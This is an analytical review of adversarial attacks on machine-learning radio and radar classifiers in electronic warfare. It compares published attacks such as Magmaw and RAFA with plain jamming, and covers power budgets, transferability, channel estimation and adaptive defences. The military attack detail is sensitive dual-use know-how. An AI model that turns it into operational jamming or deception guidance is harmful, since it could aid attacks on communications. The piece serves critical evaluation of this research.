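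Magmaw's assumption about the attacker's channel is hard to carry over to war. A Wi-Fi receiver regularly sends beacons, and the channel is the same in both directions, so an attacker can learn its path to the receiver by listening. In the experiment, the team moved the attacker's antenna around and collected 2,000 measurements of that channel. An enemy interceptor sends no beacons, so the attacker would have to train on a general model of the terrain, and Magmaw doesn't show how much that would weaken the attack.

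Liu, Xu and colleagues also addressed these obstacles in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*. Their attack, RAFA, is designed for an attacker who shares no clock with the victim and whose perturbation the channel distorts. According to Chang and colleagues, RAFA targets only the publicly known opening of a packet, so it would not work on unknown data. That limit could matter less in war than it seems, because an opening that never changes is the part of a packet an interceptor is most likely to recognise.

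The receiver's filters are another obstacle. A radar correlates the signal it receives with a copy of its own pulse. This step, called matched filtering, concentrates an echo's energy into a sharp peak. In the simulation by Xing and colleagues, the pulse lasts 20 microseconds and has a bandwidth of 10 MHz. The product of the two is 200, so the filter can raise an echo by up to 23 dB relative to interference that doesn't resemble the pulse. A classifier placed after such a filter would receive a much weaker perturbation. Xing and colleagues attack classifiers that take the signal before it is filtered. They aim to make the network misidentify the jamming while the false targets still appear in the filter's output, and in one simulated example the main peak kept its full height.

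The study also simulated clock drift, phase rotation and noise. It counted only signals that the classifier still recognised after distortion alone, so that errors caused by the distortion were not credited to the attack. The study's attack had a 100% success rate at every time shift and phase tested, while older attacks fell to about 72% at some settings. This result is less remarkable than it sounds, because the test began with 256 signals selected for perturbations that already worked, and the distortion moved each signal and its perturbation together. The test therefore covers a jammer altering its own jamming signal, but not the harder case of a separate transmitter trying to perturb someone else's signal.

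### Classifiers that change

A classifier's owner may retrain it, replace it or let it learn in the field. For intrusion detection, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is even less practical when models change, and criticises earlier reviews for ignoring how modern models do so. Military software also seems to be moving towards more frequent updates. RTX advertises its radar warning system partly as a way to deploy AI capabilities faster, which suggests that a model copied from a captured receiver could soon be out of date.

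Retraining alone is a weaker defence than it may seem. Zhang and colleagues' A1 test, in which only the random seed differed, in effect simulates an attacker who stole a copy of the classifier before its latest retraining. Against their protocol classifier, FGSM kept most of its effect, while DeepFool lost more than a third. An owner would gain more protection by changing the input format or the network family than by retraining the same model.

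A classifier can also learn to adapt. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* starts from a weakness of adversarial training, the usual defence, in which a network trains on perturbed signals. Training on FGSM, for example, often leaves a network open to the Carlini-Wagner attack. The remedy it proposes is meta-learning, which trains a network to be easy to retrain. Treat each attack type as a task $T_i$ with its own loss. Starting from shared weights $\theta$, the method takes a small step on each task:

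$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{T_i}(\theta)$$

It then changes the shared weights so that the networks obtained after those steps do well:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_{T_i}(\theta_i')$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The first formula simulates training the network on a new attack in the field, where only a few examples are available. The second favours starting parameters from which this brief training is enough. After deployment, the classifier adjusts to its new channel using a small number of labelled pilot signals, and the paper reports a significant improvement in accuracy when attacks and changed conditions occur together.

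This defence needs labelled examples, which a radio can get from pilots, the known symbols that its partner sends. An interceptor listening to an enemy doesn't know what the enemy will send, so it would have to work out the labels by slower analysis. A friendly receiver facing a jammer is therefore better able to adapt than an eavesdropper facing a disguised transmitter.

Defenders can try to train against the attack. Chang and colleagues gave the defender the architecture of Magmaw's generator but not its weights, and the defender trained the receiver on perturbations from its own version of the generator. The receiver stayed vulnerable and also became worse at reconstructing clean signals. A detector trained to spot the perturbations did little better than guessing, even after further training on signals collected during the attack. The generator can produce a new perturbation every time,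 so the attacker could keep changing the attack.

### Cheaper ways to do the same damage

Even an attack that works may not be worth using. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems, and that this is why security staff have not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or from an attacker computing gradients.

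"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" examines data from a working detector of phishing websites, which was unsure about some 9,000 pages in July 2022. The vast majority of these were unlike anything in its training data, and the pages studied more closely used tricks that have been around for decades. The paper's explanation is that attackers pick the method that achieves their goal with the least money and effort. Researchers seldom measure either. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

 

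This evidence comes from civil systems and should not be applied to electronic warfare without qualification. A criminal can move on to an easier victim, while an armed force may have to deal with one particular receiver and has engineers and money to spend on it. Apruzzese and colleagues also qualify their own claim, answering the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

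Still, the question of whether adversarial attacks are worth the effort applies to radio, where simpler attacks also work well. The simplest is to transmit noise. Against the signal detector that Li and colleagues attacked, noise did more than four fifths as much damage as an adversarial signal of equal strength. A stronger alternative is to alter the signal by hand, for example by turning 16-QAM into 64-QAM at a PSR of about -14 dB. A transmitter could do this to its own signal without knowing anything about the enemy's network. PGD did serious damage at -20 dB, but it used the target's weights. With a surrogate that has half the white-box effect, PGD needs 6 dB more power, which also puts it at -14 dB.

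Conventional attacks on radio links need more power than adversarial ones. Chang and colleagues cite attacks that replace part of a cellular signal with the attacker's own, which typically need about half to twice the power of the legitimate signal. They argue that strong interference is easy to notice and brings a quick response from the network operator. In war, a jammer that gives away its position may draw fire, so a weaker signal is valuable.

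### Two cases

How realistic the assumptions are depends on whether the attacker is a force disguising its own transmissions from a silent enemy receiver or a jammer facing a radio whose transmissions reveal its decisions.

| Premise | Force disguising its own signals | Jammer facing a radio that reacts |
|---|---|---|
| A learned classifier drives a decision | The force has to guess | The decisions are visible, but not how the radio makes them |
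| Similar signals | Perfect copies of its own signals | Recordings from a different place |
| Labels or feedback | None | At most one bit per action |
| Arrival | Same path and timing as the signal | Separate path and uncertain timing |
| Classifier stays the same | The enemy can retrain unnoticed | The radio can adapt using pilots |
| Better than the alternatives | Competes with changing the signal by hand | Competes with plain jamming |

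A force that disguises its own signals avoids the worst of the channel problem, because the perturbation leaves the same antenna as the signal. But if the enemy replaces its classifier, or never had one, the force gets no sign that the perturbation does nothing and keeps sending it.

The disguise also weakens reception at the force's own receivers. Suppose a friendly receiver has an SNR of 20 dB and treats the perturbation as noise. Its effective SNR falls to 17 dB at a PSR of -20 dB, and to 9.6 dB at -10 dB. If the perturbation is universal, the two friendly radios can agree on it in advance and the receiver can subtract it. Chang and colleagues' tests suggest that this would work. A receiver that knew Magmaw's perturbation, channel and timing could cancel the attack completely, but without the timing it reduced the effect by 21% at most. Timing should be less of a problem for friendly radios,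 which already synchronise with each other. A perturbation tailored to each window can't be shared beforehand, because it depends on data that the receiver doesn't have yet.

This force could add the attack with little effort. The attack could slow an interceptor's work, but a commander could not safely plan on the enemy misclassifying the signal.

A jammer can learn a radio's decisions by observing whether it transmits. It can also use those transmissions to estimate its channel to the radio, as Magmaw's attacker does with Wi-Fi beacons. This works only if the radio sends and receives on the same frequency and the channel changes slowly, so that the channel is the same in both directions. An interceptor that never transmits reveals neither its decisions nor its channel.

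The jammer has to time its perturbation to a signal that somebody else controls. Its opponent can also adapt with labelled pilots or deliberately take wrong actions, as Erpek and colleagues' transmitter did. Ordinary interference is an easier alternative. Their jammer used a network only to decide when to transmit it, and still cut the radio's throughput by more than 90%. A perturbation would have to match that with much less power to be worth the extra difficulty.

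### How much of the power advantage survives

People who consider these attacks realistic point first to how little power they need. Ma and colleagues' universal perturbation fooled most packets with less than 2% of the signal's power, while noise of the same power had almost no effect. Magmaw worked through real antennas with at most a tenth of the signal's power. A jammer that needs 10 dB less power can be about three times as far away in free space, or nearly twice as far over ground where signals fade faster. Attacks also transfer more broadly than early results suggested. Xing and colleagues' attack transferred from convolutional networks to transformers more than half the time, and Chang and colleagues' attack transferred between architectures without requiring knowledge of the content the target was carrying. Commercial software-defined radios are enough to carry out these attacks.

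Sceptics answer that, in the field, several losses reduce the same power advantage. Suppose a white-box perturbation works at a PSR of -20 dB and an ordinary jammer needs 0 dB, which gives the attacker a 20 dB advantage. A surrogate whose gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with the target's loses 12 dB of it. The remaining 8 dB has to cover the unknown phase, the uncertain timing, the receiver's filters and the lack of any label to correct mistakes. The impressive results each avoided some of these losses. Ma and colleagues never transmitted their perturbation, and Chang and colleagues measured their channel to the victim beforehand.

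The sceptics have the stronger case for a separate jammer, which faces all of these difficulties and could use plain jamming instead. For a force altering its own signal, the channel and timing cause little difficulty, and the optimists' numbers are closer to what it could expect. The remaining uncertainty is the enemy's classifier. A convincing test would attack a classifier that someone other than the attackers had trained, on signals the attackers had not seen, and compare the results with those of noise and hand-made deception transmitted at the same power. None of the experiments described so far meets all of those conditions.
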